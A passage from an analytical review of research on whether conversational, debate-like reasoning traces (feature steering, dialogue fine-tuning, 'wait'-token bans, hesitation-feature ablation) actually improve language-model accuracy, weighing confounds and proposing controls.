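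One reasonable explanation for the lopsided result is that the unsteered model mostly solves easy puzzles, where the first or second combination works and there is nothing to argue about. Conversation could then be useless on those puzzles but valuable on the rest. But the effect would then depend on hard puzzles that need many attempts, where extra search would also help most. Because −10 doesn't cleanly remove the feature, this half of the experiment is weak evidence for either side. Experiments that remove hesitation features outright, discussed later, are more informative.

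### Comparison with 600 other features

To check whether any strong steering would have moved the model out of its short, flat style, Kim and colleagues steered with 300 randomly selected conversational features and 300 randomly selected non-conversational ones, each at twice its maximum activation. Accuracy was 4.17 points higher on average with the conversational features than with the non-conversational ones (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 6.8). Accuracy with feature 30939 was much higher than the average for either group.

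This control makes a purely generic effect of steering unlikely, but it doesn't isolate conversation, because only the conversational features had to be active near the start of a sentence. A feature for sentence openings might lead the model to begin new steps, whether the opening is "Oh!" in a chat or "Next" in a recipe, and that could account for the 4.17 points.

The standard for "conversational" was also lower here than for the main feature. A feature only needed a conversation ratio above the average for all features, which may well be far below 50%. With such a loose standard, any real effect of conversation could be larger than the 4.17-point difference, and it is harder to tell what caused that difference.

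The advantage of feature 30939 over the averages is hard to interpret for a different reason. Kim and colleagues selected it deliberately and the others at random, and an average hides any ordinary feature that works just as well. Their data can't reliably identify such features, because they tested each random feature on only 16 puzzles. If a feature had no effect and the model had a 27.1% chance of solving each puzzle, the model would still have about a 1.3% chance of solving nine or more of the 16. Among 300 such features, about four would appear to match the 54.8% achieved with feature 30939 by luck.

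### What does such a feature respond to?

A feature's label can be misleading. In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested features that appear to track reasoning. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 features that best separated reasoning traces from ordinary web text. They then inserted into ordinary text a few of the words that most strongly activate each feature. Between 45% and 90% of the features became noticeably more active, although the text still contained no reasoning.

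One of the models Ma and colleagues tested was the distilled Llama that Kim and colleagues steered, this time at layer 19. Inserted words activated 77 of its 100 candidate features from mathematical traces and 59 of those from general questions. Ma and colleagues used each feature's strongest response across several ways of inserting words, which raises these counts. The effect was large for 46 and 25 features, respectively.

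A language model then tested 248 of the features, from across all the models, that had passed the word test. It wrote ordinary text that activated them, such as a complaint beginning "Okay, the biggest issue with this coffee machine". It also paraphrased reasoning that had activated them until it no longer did so. None of the 248 met the standard for a genuine reasoning feature.

That standard is strict, because a feature that really tracked doubt might reasonably respond to a bare "wait", which expresses doubt. Ma and colleagues also point out that reasoning could be spread over many features, which their tests wouldn't detect. They didn't test feature 30939, which Kim and colleagues found by looking for conversation rather than reasoning.

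Their results cast more doubt on the "conversational" label than on the accuracy gain. Kim and colleagues describe feature 30939 as active on words like "Oh!", so it may do little more than detect a type of exclamation. Nothing about it shows that the model represents two speakers. But turning the feature up could still improve accuracy just by making such words more likely, through the verbal habit described earlier.

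Ma and colleagues also steered three features in a different model, Gemma-3-12B, and none improved accuracy. On GPQA, accuracy fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3% with the three features respectively. The first two drops are severe, although they call the changes minimal in their abstract. These results suggest that amplifying a feature that looks like reasoning can easily do harm.

Steering results vary so much between models and features that a single success is hard to generalise. The persona-vector steering described earlier raised accuracy slightly in three models and lowered it sharply in a fourth. Kim and colleagues steered only one model, with 8 billion parameters, on one task, Countdown, and did not steer R1 or QwQ-32B. Persistence also helps unusually much on Countdown, since wrong attempts carry no penalty and a right one is easy to recognise. In chemistry, by contrast, a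 model that doesn't know a reaction can't find it by trying combinations.

### The control that would decide

The simplest useful test would be to start each unsteered trace with the words "Okay, so I have this problem" and let the model continue. If accuracy rose to around 55%, getting the model into its usual style would explain most of the Countdown result.

The next step would be to give every condition the same token budget per puzzle and repeat the test at several budgets, say 500, 2,000 and 8,000 tokens. A program would check each answer, and if it was wrong, the model would start again until it solved the puzzle or ran out of tokens. Adding trace length to a regression wouldn't work as well, because steering itself changes the length, and some traces may be short because the puzzle was easy.

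Even with equal budgets, feature 30939 might help by starting new steps rather than by making the text conversational. To test this, researchers would need to compare it with non-social features that are about as rare, are active as often at the start of a sentence, and increase the number of combinations tried by about the same amount, but occur mainly in text by one person, such as lab notes or instructions. They should choose the features and strengths on one set of puzzles and measure accuracy on another. With 1,024 puzzles per feature instead of 16, the standard error of each feature's accuracy would be about 1.6 percentage points instead of 11 or 12.

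If the matched features raised accuracy as much as feature 30939 at every budget, conversation would have no special role in the steering result. If feature 30939 and other social features consistently raised accuracy much more than the matched features, something about the conversational form would be helping the model beyond the extra search.

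## Do models trained on dialogue learn to reason faster?

Kim and colleagues found that small models first trained on written dialogues learned Countdown faster than models first trained on monologues about the same puzzles. But the Countdown dialogue printed in their paper contains a wrong turn and a correction that the matching monologue lacks, and other researchers have produced a similar boost with single-voice text full of backtracking. The faster learning is probably real, but self-correction alone may explain it.

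### Rewarding only the answer

Kim and colleagues began with a simpler question, whether conversation appears when nobody asks for it. They took Qwen-2.5-3B, a base model with 3 billion parameters, and gave it 250 steps of reinforcement learning on Countdown with this reward:

R = 0.9 × accuracy + 0.1 × format

Both terms are either 0 or 1. A right answer in the right format earns 1 point, a wrong answer in the right format earns 0.1, and the style of the reasoning doesn't affect the score. The training algorithm, PPO, resembles the one used to train R1-Zero, but it compares each attempt's score with a second network's prediction instead of with the scores of other attempts at the same problem.

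Every ten steps, the researchers tested the model on 1,024 puzzles that it hadn't trained on. Accuracy rose from near zero to about 58%. (The supplement gives a total reward of 0.5665 for the same kind of run, which means an accuracy of only 52% if every answer had the right format, so the true figure may be a little lower.)

Question-and-answer sequences increased first, followed by perspective shifts and conflicts. Perspective shifts peaked around step 160 and then declined. Reconciliation barely grew, which Kim and colleagues take as a sign that the approaches in a trace compete rather than merge. Among the cognitive behaviours, verification rose the most, and it rose together with question-and-answer sequences.

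So rewarding right answers can make these behaviours more common without any fine-tuning on dialogue. But, as with R1-Zero, it also strengthens habits that accompany right answers without helping to produce them.

The counts also have a problem. The supplement includes a trace with the numbers 3, 56, 66 and 44 and a target of 14, and the main text quotes it to illustrate the model at step 120. The trace opens with a list of four sums, each followed by a note that the result isn't 14. The judge scored this list as four question-and-answer sequences, four perspective shifts, four conflicts and four verifications. By this standard, a model that tries more combinations automatically scores as more conversational, so the rising curve for conflict may largely be a count of failed attempts.

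This is the trace, mentioned earlier, in which the judge found a second perspective that comments on the lack of progress. The comments don't help much. The model makes eight attempts, all using only addition and subtraction, and when calculated correctly they give only four different totals (163 and 37 appear three times each). After the remark "It seems like we need to rethink our approach", the next attempt gives 37 again. The model ends by suggesting that the puzzle might be impossible, but 44 − 3 × (66 − 56) = 14 solves it. One failure is little evidence about the model's accuracy, but it does show that a model can say it needs a new approach and then not try one.

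The late decline in perspective shifts is harder to interpret. Kim and colleagues suggest that the model had become able to reach answers with fewer of them, in which case the shifts could still have been useful earlier in training. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) saw something similar in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* when they trained the same base model on Countdown. At first the model wrote remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high", but later it tried one solution after another, without commenting on them, until it found the right one.

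### A head start from dialogues

To test whether conversation helps a model learn, Kim and colleagues added a fine-tuning stage before the reinforcement learning. They had the instruction-tuned Qwen-2.5-32B write 3,600 dialogues about Countdown puzzles, 1,200 each with two, three and four speakers. Each dialogue starts with short descriptions of the speakers, such as an "Extrovert mathematician" and an "Analytical engineer", and ends with the group's answer. The researchers sampled 600 of the dialogues that reached a correct answer and used 500 for training and 100 for validation. They also generated monologues with correct answers to the same 600 puzzles.

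They then fine-tuned one copy of Qwen-2.5-3B on the dialogues and another on the monologues, and gave both the same reinforcement learning as before. They repeated the comparison with Llama-3.2-3B. The table shows accuracy during the reinforcement learning.

| | Dialogues first | Monologues first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B, step 40 | 38% | 28% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, step 70 | 11% | 5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, step 150 | 40% | 18% |

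With 1,024 test puzzles, the standard error of these differences is at most about 2 percentage points, so the choice of puzzles can't explain them. Chance in training might explain some of the differences, because two reinforcement learning runs with identical settings can improve at different rates, and Kim and colleagues don't mention repeating the runs. But the differences go in the same direction in two model families, which makes chance a somewhat less likely explanation.

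It's less clear whether training on dialogues leads to a better model in the end. The main text says that the dialogue-trained models "reach higher asymptotic accuracy", meaning they level off higher, but the caption under the learning curves says that the two groups "eventually converge". For Qwen, convergence is plausible, since step 40 is early in a run of 250 steps, and another caption says that even the model with no fine-tuning eventually catches up with the dialogue-trained one. For Llama, the monologue-trained model would have to more than double its accuracy in the last 100 steps to catch up, although the text says it had reached a plateau. Kim and colleagues don't give the final accuracies as numbers. The text and the caption together support only the claim that dialogue-trained models learn faster.

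The models with no fine-tuning learned more slowly than both fine-tuned groups, so some of the benefit of the dialogues must come from training on worked examples, whatever their style.

### From arithmetic to political claims

Kim and colleagues also tested whether the benefit carries over to a very different task. They fine-tuned models on Countdown dialogues and then used reinforcement learning to train them to judge 23,299 statements from PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site. The models had to choose between true, half true and false, although the paper's main text describes the task as telling true headlines from fabricated ones. Models fine-tuned on dialogues improved faster at first than models without fine-tuning.

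This test had no monologue group, so it can't show that the dialogue format transfers. Training on 500 puzzles with tidy monologue solutions might have given the same head start, for instance by teaching the model to reason before answering and to finish with a clear verdict. The monologue results from the Countdown experiment can't serve as the comparison either, because a different model, GPT-4.1, wrote the dialogues for this test.

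### What was in the training texts?

The Countdown comparison holds the puzzles and final answers constant, but the reasoning between puzzle and answer differs in more than structure. Kim and colleagues nevertheless conclude that "conversational structure itself" drives the improvement.

In the printed Countdown example, the numbers are 25, 30, 3 and 4 and the target is 32. In the dialogue, the speakers subtract 25 from 30 and multiply by 4. One points out that this gives 20, not 32. Another says "Wait, let me recalculate", and the group arrives at (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. In the monologue, the writer subtracts 25 from 30, adds 3, multiplies by 4 and confirms the result. A model trained only on the monologue would get an example of a final check but none of correcting a mistake.

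Most first attempts at a puzzle like Countdown fail. Training a model on 500 solutions that go straight to the target therefore leaves a serious gap, because they give it few examples of how to continue after a failed attempt.

The prompts probably widened the gap. Kim and colleagues told the model that wrote the dialogues not to be "overly positive or polite" and that "disagreements can be helpful for the reasoning". For the monologues, they asked only for step-by-step reasoning, with no equivalent encouragement for the model to doubt its own steps.

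The supplement includes three more pairs of dialogue and monologue as examples of the fine-tuning data, though none is a Countdown puzzle. In a number theory problem, one speaker rejects the numbers 2 and 7, wrongly claiming that they share a factor, and the other speaker objects. The monologue on the same problem doesn't contain that mistake. The other two dialogues contain no mistakes or disagreements. In one, three speakers track who is holding which coloured ball after a series of swaps, and each takes the next step, so without the names it would be an ordinary worked solution.

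So not every dialogue contains a correction, and four examples are too few to estimate how many do. Kim and colleagues could have used their judge to count the corrections in both sets of training texts, but they don't report doing so.

### The same boost from a single voice

Kim and colleagues modelled their experiment on earlier work by Gandhi and colleagues, who tested self-correction without dialogue. Gandhi and colleagues started by asking why Qwen-2.5-3B reached about 60% accuracy on Countdown and Llama-3.2-3B only about 30% under identical reinforcement learning. Before this training, Qwen already verified, backtracked, set subgoals and worked backwards from the target much more often than Llama.

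Gandhi and colleagues tested whether these habits caused the difference by teaching them to Llama before reinforcement learning. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, write solutions to Countdown puzzles in which a single reasoner used specified habits, then fine-tuned Llama on 1,000 examples of each kind. One set used all four habits. Another used only backtracking, and its prompt prohibited the other three.

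With this preparation, Llama matched Qwen. During reinforcement learning, a model prepared with all four habits began to backtrack and verify more, and to set subgoals and work backwards less, apparently because the first two habits were more useful for Countdown.

Surprisingly, Llama did just as well after training only on solutions that showed the right habits but ended in a wrong answer as it did after training on correct ones. One possible explanation is that fine-tuning teaches the model to keep trying, and reinforcement learning then teaches it which attempts succeed. This could also explain why Kim and colleagues' two training sets aren't equally useful, even though both have correct answers.

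Gandhi and colleagues tested whether longer text alone would help. They replaced the reasoning with meaningless placeholders of the same length, and accuracy stayed at about 30–35%. Another of their experiments had a better control, since placeholders are a weak substitute for real reasoning. They selected mathematical web pages that showed the four habits and others that showed hardly any, and had a model rewrite both sets as questions with reasoning and answers, with 8.3 million tokens in each set. Llama matched Qwen under reinforcement learning after further pre-training on the first set, but it improved little after training on the second. Both sets contained real mathematics in the same format, so the habits are the most likely explanation for the difference.

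Gandhi and colleagues didn't train on dialogue, so their results don't rule out an extra benefit from it. The results also can't be compared directly with those of Kim and colleagues, who used half as many fine-tuning examples, a different model to write them, and smaller batches in reinforcement learning.

Defenders of the society of thought could count backtracking as a kind of conversation, since a remark like "This approach won't work" would be a conflict or a perspective shift under Kim and colleagues' definitions. They would then be claiming that models learn faster from text in which someone notices and corrects mistakes, which is close to what Gandhi and colleagues had already found. To claim something new, they would have to argue that a correction works better when it comes from someone else.

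### The missing control

Testing that claim requires a monologue that is about as long as the dialogue and has as many corrections. The easiest way to make one is to rewrite each dialogue as one person's notes, with every calculation, mistake and correction left in place. In the number theory example, "You're right. I overlooked that" would become "No, I overlooked something". The researchers would replace the descriptions of the speakers with equally relevant text of about the same length.

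The reverse, a set of dialogues in which nobody makes a mistake, is also useful. The dialogue about the coloured balls is an example. The table shows which combinations the two studies covered.

| | With mistakes and corrections | With few or none |
|---|---|---|
| Several speakers | Kim and colleagues, at least in some dialogues | Not tested separately |
| One speaker | Gandhi and colleagues | Both studies |

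All four kinds of text should go through the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, with several runs of each. If dialogues with corrections clearly beat monologues with the same corrections, Kim and colleagues would have good evidence for their view. If the two did equally well, a second speaker would add nothing.

In the Llama experiment, Kim and colleagues merged the speakers' contributions into a single block of reasoning to keep the sequence lengths comparable. The merged text, which kept the corrections, still produced a large advantage, so the model doesn't seem to need a separate block for each speaker.

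Wen, Ji and colleagues (2025) come closest to the missing comparison in *ThinkPatterns-21k*, although they didn't use reinforcement learning. They had GPT-4o write several kinds of thinking to go between each of 21,000 instructions and its response, keeping the response the same. The monologues averaged 1,300 tokens, while the self-debates, in which opposing perspectives argue, averaged 1,487 tokens and 24 turns. The monologues could also explore alternatives. A model trained on them wrote "Wait, perhaps we could consider it from another angle" in the middle of its thinking.

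Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models of four sizes on each kind of text. The table shows how often an LLM judge preferred the models' responses to an older GPT-4 model's, first on AlpacaEval 2 (adjusted for length) and then on Arena-Hard.

| Model size | No thinking | Monologue | Self-debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 11.5% / 23.4% | 24.7% / 32.5% | 22.0% / 25.2% |
| 7 billion | 20.8% / 44.3% | 25.3% / 31.2% | 34.6% / 42.4% |
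| 14 billion | 29.5% / 53.6% | 44.7% / 66.2% | 44.0% / 50.7% |
| 32 billion | 40.8% / 68.0% | 47.9% / 71.6% | 45.9% / 70.6% |

Monologue did better at three of the four sizes, though sometimes by a margin too small to matter. Self-debate won clearly at 7 billion parameters, where monologue did surprisingly badly and scored below no thinking on Arena-Hard. If dialogue were a generally better format for learning to think, it should have won more often. But Wen and colleagues measured which responses a judge liked, mostly on open-ended requests, rather than how quickly a model learns to find right answers. Their result is a reason to doubt that the format is important, but it can't replace the missing control on Countdown.

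### Dialogue in a larger reasoning model

Kim and colleagues trained models that are tiny by current standards. In *DialogueReason*, Shu, Huang and colleagues (2025) worked with models about ten times as large, including QwQ-32B, which already reasons at length. They trained QwQ-32B to reason as a dialogue, using PPO and a reward for correct answers. For each question, the trained model invents a scene and a cast of characters with different expertise. In one example, it discusses one question in a "Quantum Café" and the next in a "Theoretical Physics Hall" with new characters.

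Shu and colleagues tested the model on prompts that join up to ten unrelated questions. Each pair in the table gives the accuracy of the original QwQ-32B first and this model's second.

| Questions per prompt | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.4% / 73.1% | 97.6% / 97.1% | 65.9% / 63.1% |
| 3 | 58.1% / 64.0% | 95.2% / 95.2% | 58.7% / 59.0% |
| 8 | 35.1% / 50.0% | 91.6% / 93.6% | 49.5% / 53.7% |
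| 10 | 26.7% / 37.7% | 89.6% / 91.5% | 45.7% / 52.2% |

On single questions, the model trained on dialogue was slightly less accurate than the original on all three benchmarks, and 86.9% accurate overall against the original's 88.1%. People who claim that internal debate makes a model more accurate are usually talking about single questions.

The dialogue model did much better when given several questions at once, especially on AIME. However, the failures that Shu and colleagues describe in the original model have little to do with a lack of debate. In one case, it worked only on the first of five questions and never answered the rest. In another, it kept jumping between questions without finishing any. Its average trace for ten AIME problems was only 3% longer than its average trace for one, so each problem got about a tenth of the usual working. Opening a new scene for every question may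 help mainly by making the model deal with each one in turn, which numbered headings in a monologue might also do.

The original QwQ-32B also had no further training, while the dialogue model had an extra round of reinforcement learning on mathematics. Without a comparison in which QwQ-32B gets the same extra round in its usual style, one can't tell how much of the advantage on joined questions comes from dialogue and how much from more training. Shu and colleagues don't compare learning speed, so their results aren't direct evidence about the head start in Countdown.

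### Learning from records of real debates

In *AgentArk*, Luo, Jin and colleagues (2026) used debates between copies of a model to train a single model. Five copies answered a question, read one another's reasoning and revised their own for up to three rounds. Luo and colleagues kept reasoning that led to a correct answer and gave priority to cases where a copy corrected its initial mistake after criticism. They trained this student model, which was usually smaller, in three ways: on the reasoning itself, on several different correct solutions to each problem, and by reinforcement learning with a reward for each good step.

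On average, the students scored 4.8% higher than the same models without this training and slightly lower than a full debate. They gained an average of 4–6% on the kind of task they had trained on and 1–3% on others. An LLM judge also found that they checked their own work more. With the step-by-step reward, the score it gave them for verifying intermediate results rose from 2.41 to 4.07.

These results show that a single model can learn something useful from records of debate, but selecting corrected mistakes creates the same problem as in the Countdown dialogues. The students may have improved because they saw many successful corrections, regardless of who made the objections.

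Luo and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on records from self-consistency, a method in which a model solves a problem several times independently and the most common answer is chosen, so no attempt responds to another. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 88.2% to about 88.6%, practically the same as with records of debate. Gains this small make the comparison a weak test of whether either method is better, but it gives no sign that the improvement depended on training with debate.

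Luo and colleagues also let a model learn from its own attempts, with no debate and no larger teacher. That raised its accuracy on GSM8K by 0.99%, while training on the debates with a step-by-step reward raised it by 1.62%. The extra 0.63% could come from the debate itself or from the larger model that wrote it.

A student model trained on debates doesn't necessarily write anything that looks like a debate. In a case study by Luo and colleagues, the untrained model corrected itself repeatedly, while the student worked through the problem methodically and got the right answer without those corrections.

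## Does accuracy fall when the debate is edited out?

If the conversational structure of a trace helps a model find the right answer, removing only that structure should make the model less accurate. In most experiments that try this, accuracy falls little or not at all. The losses are larger on hard competition problems, especially in smaller models. But no experiment has removed only the structure. Most target words such as "Wait", and models can keep checking their work without them.

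Traces with more words that signal debate tend to be less accurate, as *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (2026) also found. But hard problems could cause both the extra words and the errors, so removing the words is more informative than counting them.

Suppose a model writes "46 × 2 = 94. Wait, that's wrong, it's 92." Researchers can intervene in four ways:

- They can reword the passage as "46 × 2 is 92, not 94", which keeps the correction but not the conversational tone.
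- They can delete or alter the correction itself, which tests whether its content matters.
- They can ban the word "Wait" while the model writes, although the model may still write "That's wrong".
- They can switch off internal features that promote such words, which may also make the model less likely to correct itself.

Rewording comes closest to testing the structure, because it is the only one of the four meant to keep the content.

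### Seven ways to disturb a trace

The largest study of such edits comes from von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* They tested nine reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, on 600 mathematics, 231 science and 326 logic problems that all the models had already solved. They cut each model's own trace at one of five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, and made one of these changes:

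| Change | What the researchers did |
|---|---|
| Rewording | Had another model rewrite the whole trace up to the cut |
| Continuation | Added one sensible step by another model |
| Random characters | Scattered them through the last step until it was unreadable |
| Wikipedia text | Replaced the last step with an unrelated paragraph |
| Wrong step | Added a plausible but incorrect step |
| False fact | Added an invented mathematical statement |
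| Unrelated reasoning | Replaced the last step with the start of reasoning about another topic |

The original model then continued the trace eight times. The researchers called it robust if at least five of the eight continuations reached the right answer.

The models nearly always recovered. After a paragraph of American history appeared in a problem about a two-digit number, one model wrote "Wait, hold on, that's about slavery and the Civil War" and returned to the problem. In another test, on logic problems, the researchers inserted five wrong steps, with a paragraph of the model's own reasoning between them. QwQ-32B still got 99.1% right, but the smallest model's accuracy fell from 63.4% after one wrong step to 45.6% after five.

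To study how models recover from changes to their reasoning, von Recum and colleagues had a language model classify the 20 sentences after each change. A sentence counted as doubtful if it indicated that the earlier reasoning contained errors or irrelevant information. In undisturbed traces, 15.3% of sentences were doubtful. The share jumped after most of the changes and returned to normal within about five sentences. The share was slightly higher in traces that eventually reached the right answer.

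They also grouped 100,000 sentences classified as doubtful by meaning. The largest group contains remarks like "Wait, no", and the second largest contains remarks like "Let me switch gears and focus on that". But the ten largest groups cover less than 5% of the sentences, and two of the ten contain ordinary mathematics, such as a statement about greatest common divisors, so the category probably includes some sentences that express no doubt. The classifier agreed well with human raters (0.87, where 1 is perfect), but half of the sentences in that check were variations on ten typical expressions of doubt, which are easy to recognise.

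### Did the loss of doubt cause the errors?

Rewording lowered robustness more consistently than any other change, although the scores stayed high. It also removed about half of the doubt. In the reworded text, 6.8% of sentences expressed doubt, and the models' continuations were similar, at 7.6%. Von Recum and colleagues conclude that models lose a signal for correcting themselves when rewording suppresses doubt.

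That is possible, but the rewording changed much more than doubt. The other six changes affected a single step, but this one replaced everything up to the cut. For example, an opening such as "Okay, so I need to solve this problem" became "To solve this problem, I need to find a two-digit number". As in the steering experiment, the flat style may have made the model less persistent in general. Seven models wrote 22–62% less after the rewording, but Llama-Nemotron-8B wrote more than three times as much as before, so a more formal trace doesn't always make a model stop early.

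Some of the rewording was also inaccurate. GPT-5.1 compared 100 reworded traces from each subject with the originals and judged that 7% in mathematics, 8% in logic and 2% in science were not equivalent. The models could often have recovered from these errors, but a few inaccurately reworded traces can still account for much of a small drop in accuracy when nearly all the others lead to correct answers.

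In a more direct test, the researchers added the word "Wait" after each change. On the logic problems, this raised the share of robust traces by 3.0 percentage points after an early rewording and by 0.2 points after a late one. The gain was about one point or less after a wrong step or false fact. It was 20.5 points after an early switch to another topic, possibly because "Wait" interrupted the digression. The researchers didn't try a neutral phrase such as "Back to the problem", which might have worked as well.

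The rewording result is therefore only weak evidence that expressed doubt plays a role. A better test would compare two formal versions of each trace, one that keeps every doubt ("This step may be incorrect") and one that omits them. It should also use harder problems. Von Recum and colleagues chose only problems that every model could solve, which excluded those where doubt might determine whether a model succeeds.

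### Steps that hardly affect the answer

Zhao, Sun and colleagues, in a summary of their research on LessWrong, describe a way to measure how much each step in a trace affects the answer. They alter a step by slightly changing its numbers, then interrupt the model with "The final result is" and measure its confidence in the answer. They do this once with the earlier steps intact and once with those steps altered too. The True-Thinking Score is the average of the two effects:

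TTS = ½ · ( |p(C, s) − p(C, s′)| + |p(C′, s) − p(C′, s′)| )

Here p is the model's confidence in the answer, C is the earlier steps, s is the step being tested, and a prime marks an altered version. The second half of the formula accounts for steps that repeat earlier work. If a calculation is intact, altering a later check of it may change nothing, even though the check could have corrected the answer if the calculation had been wrong.

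For example, suppose altering a check lowers confidence from 96% to 94% when the earlier steps are intact, and from 60% to 10% when the earlier steps are altered too. The check's score is the average of the two drops, ½ · (0.02 + 0.50) = 0.26. Testing only with intact steps would have shown a drop of just 0.02, and the check would have seemed to have almost no effect.

Most steps scored very low. For a Qwen-2.5 model on AIME problems, the average was about 0.03, and only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3. Zhao and colleagues call steps with little effect "decorative". These include some of the steps in which the model checks its own work. About 12% of those checking steps in the Qwen model and 21% in a Nemotron model scored below 0.005.

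These results show that a trace can contain a convincing self-check that has almost no effect on the answer. They don't show that self-checks affect the answer less than other steps do, because the summary gives no comparable percentages for ordinary calculations. The method is also poorly suited to conversational remarks such as "Wait, that can't be right", which has no numbers to alter. A remark that sends the model towards a new approach may not affect its answer until many sentences later.

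*First Try Matters* found that reflection after a first answer brings little benefit in the trace where it appears, but that including such reflection in training data helps.

### Banning "Wait"

A language model scores every possible next token, and researchers can ban a word by lowering its score so far that the model practically never produces it. In *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) banned words including "wait", "hmm", "but", "however", "maybe", "check" and "verify". The table shows accuracy before and after the ban, averaged over five runs.

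| | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 91.3% → 95.5% | 73.3% → 71.3% | 66.7% → 68.0% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 90.0% → 96.0% | 70.0% → 69.3% | 59.3% → 62.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.5% → 96.7% | 81.3% → 83.3% | 66.7% → 64.4% |

The traces became 13–31% shorter, and accuracy did not consistently fall. The small changes on AIME mean little, since two percentage points is three answers out of 150.

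Three smaller, distilled Qwen3 models did worse, losing more than 5 points on AIME 2024 and more than 12 on AIME 2025. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the distillation, since Qwen3-32B was trained with reinforcement learning, but size could also explain it. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025), discouraging similar words in a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model caused only a minimal loss of accuracy, so distilled models don't always need such words.

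That study also found that inserting a single "wait" made the word about 100 times as likely over the next 20 positions. So some of what looks like debate in a trace may be a word triggering its own repetition.

The bans didn't stop the models from checking their work. In one example, Qwen3-32B rejected a false solution and checked the remaining one in both original equations without using the banned words. Without the ban, it derived essentially the same algebra five times on the same problem.

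Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026), in *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*, also tried removing a longer list of words that included "I", "we", "let" and "perhaps", which takes out much of the first-person voice. In the 7-billion-parameter distillation of R1, accuracy rose from 63.7% to 66.0% on BigBench Hard and from 21.6% to 23.4% on AIME 2024, but fell from 91.2% to 89.5% on the school problems in GSM8K. In the 1.5-billion-parameter version, accuracy fell by 5 points on AIME and 3 on GSM8K.

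The gains may be misleading because Yu and colleagues stopped every response at 4,096 tokens. The 7-billion-parameter model normally needs far more than that on AIME, so a ban that shortens traces could raise accuracy just by letting more of them finish. Researchers would have to repeat the experiment with a much higher limit before using the results as evidence that conversation is harmful.

Comparing this ban with other bans is more useful, because the same limit applied to all of them. When the researchers instead banned random ordinary words such as "large", "first" and "value", the larger model scored 61.5% on BigBench Hard and 20.1% on AIME, worse than with the conversational words banned. So banning conversational words such as "wait" and "I" hurt these models' accuracy no more than banning a set of everyday words did.

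Reflection survived here too. An LLM judge found it in many of the responses, and one response included "There must be a mistake in my understanding" before correcting its answer. Kim and colleagues' judge would probably have counted that as a conflict of perspectives. The bans are good evidence that the models don't need particular words, but we can learn little from them about disagreement, since the models could still contradict what they had written without those words.

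### High accuracy without the word

Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, examined models that hardly ever wrote "wait", rather than banning the word in models that had learned to use it. They compared 18 models before and after reinforcement learning, with no fine-tuning on reasoning traces in between. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, yet 17 of the 18 models still wrote "wait" less than once per 20,000 tokens. Similar openings, such as "hmm" and "hold on", didn't take its place.

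One of these models, Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, reached 91.4% and wrote "wait" only four times in 2.4 million tokens. Its improvement over its base model is inflated, because the base model scored 10.8% with a prompt format that suited it badly. But the final score shows that a model can solve competition problems very well while almost never writing "wait".

Reinforcement learning can remove the habit of writing "Wait". Kou and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 512 correct traces containing sentences that began with "Wait", until it wrote the word 7.5 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of reinforcement learning, the model never wrote the word in more than 3 million tokens of output, and its accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%. But the outcome depends on the training method, and in two other model families that already used "wait", reinforcement learning made the word more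 common.

OLMo-3, one of those families, writes "wait" more often after an error. Kou and colleagues gave the trained model partial solutions, some with an arithmetic error added. The model wrote "wait" within two sentences in 73.7% of the cases with an error and 25.4% of those without. So "wait" often appears when the model detects a mistake, even if models can detect mistakes without writing it.

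Kou and colleagues counted words, so their models may still have revised their work without using those words. LLM judges aren't always reliable at detecting revisions either. In a sample of 60 sentences, revisions fell from 26.0% to 12.9% during OLMo-3's training according to one judge, but rose from 1.3% to 15.9% according to human experts. A second LLM judge agreed with the experts.

### Switching off hesitation inside the model

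In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) removed the tendency to hesitate rather than individual words. They compared DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with the model it was trained from, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. In a copy of the reasoning model, they replaced the MLPs, the parts of each layer that process each token's activations separately, with those from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They then trained an add-on, the transcoder adapter, to approximate the difference between the two versions' outputs. The adapter has about 229,000 features, few of them active at once, and each represents part of what reasoning training changed in the MLPs.

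Hu and colleagues selected 4,812 features that promote "wait", "hmm", "but" or "alternatively", and 811 that respond to the formatting of the prompt, which together make up only 2.5% of the adapter. Switching off all these features reduced "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 occurrences per 1,000 tokens and more than halved the length of responses. On AMC 2023, for example, the average response fell from 7,200 tokens to 3,200. Accuracy didn't change on AMC 2023, MATH-500 or GPQA Diamond.

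On AIME 2025, the hardest of the four tests, accuracy fell from 26% to 20%, or about two of the 30 problems. The drop is too small to rely on by itself, but it fits the larger drops that Wang and colleagues found on AIME when they stopped small models from using certain words. Perhaps hesitation matters mainly when the first approach is likely to fail.

These figures come from the copy with the adapter, which was less accurate than the reasoning model. When Hu and colleagues suppressed the same features in the reasoning model, responses also became shorter, but accuracy fell more than it had in the copy. They describe this method as cruder, so some of the loss may be a side effect of the method. Switching off thousands of hesitation features removes hesitation much more thoroughly than steering feature 30939 to a negative strength, but it still doesn't separate the effect of the hesitation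 from that of the extra work that follows it.

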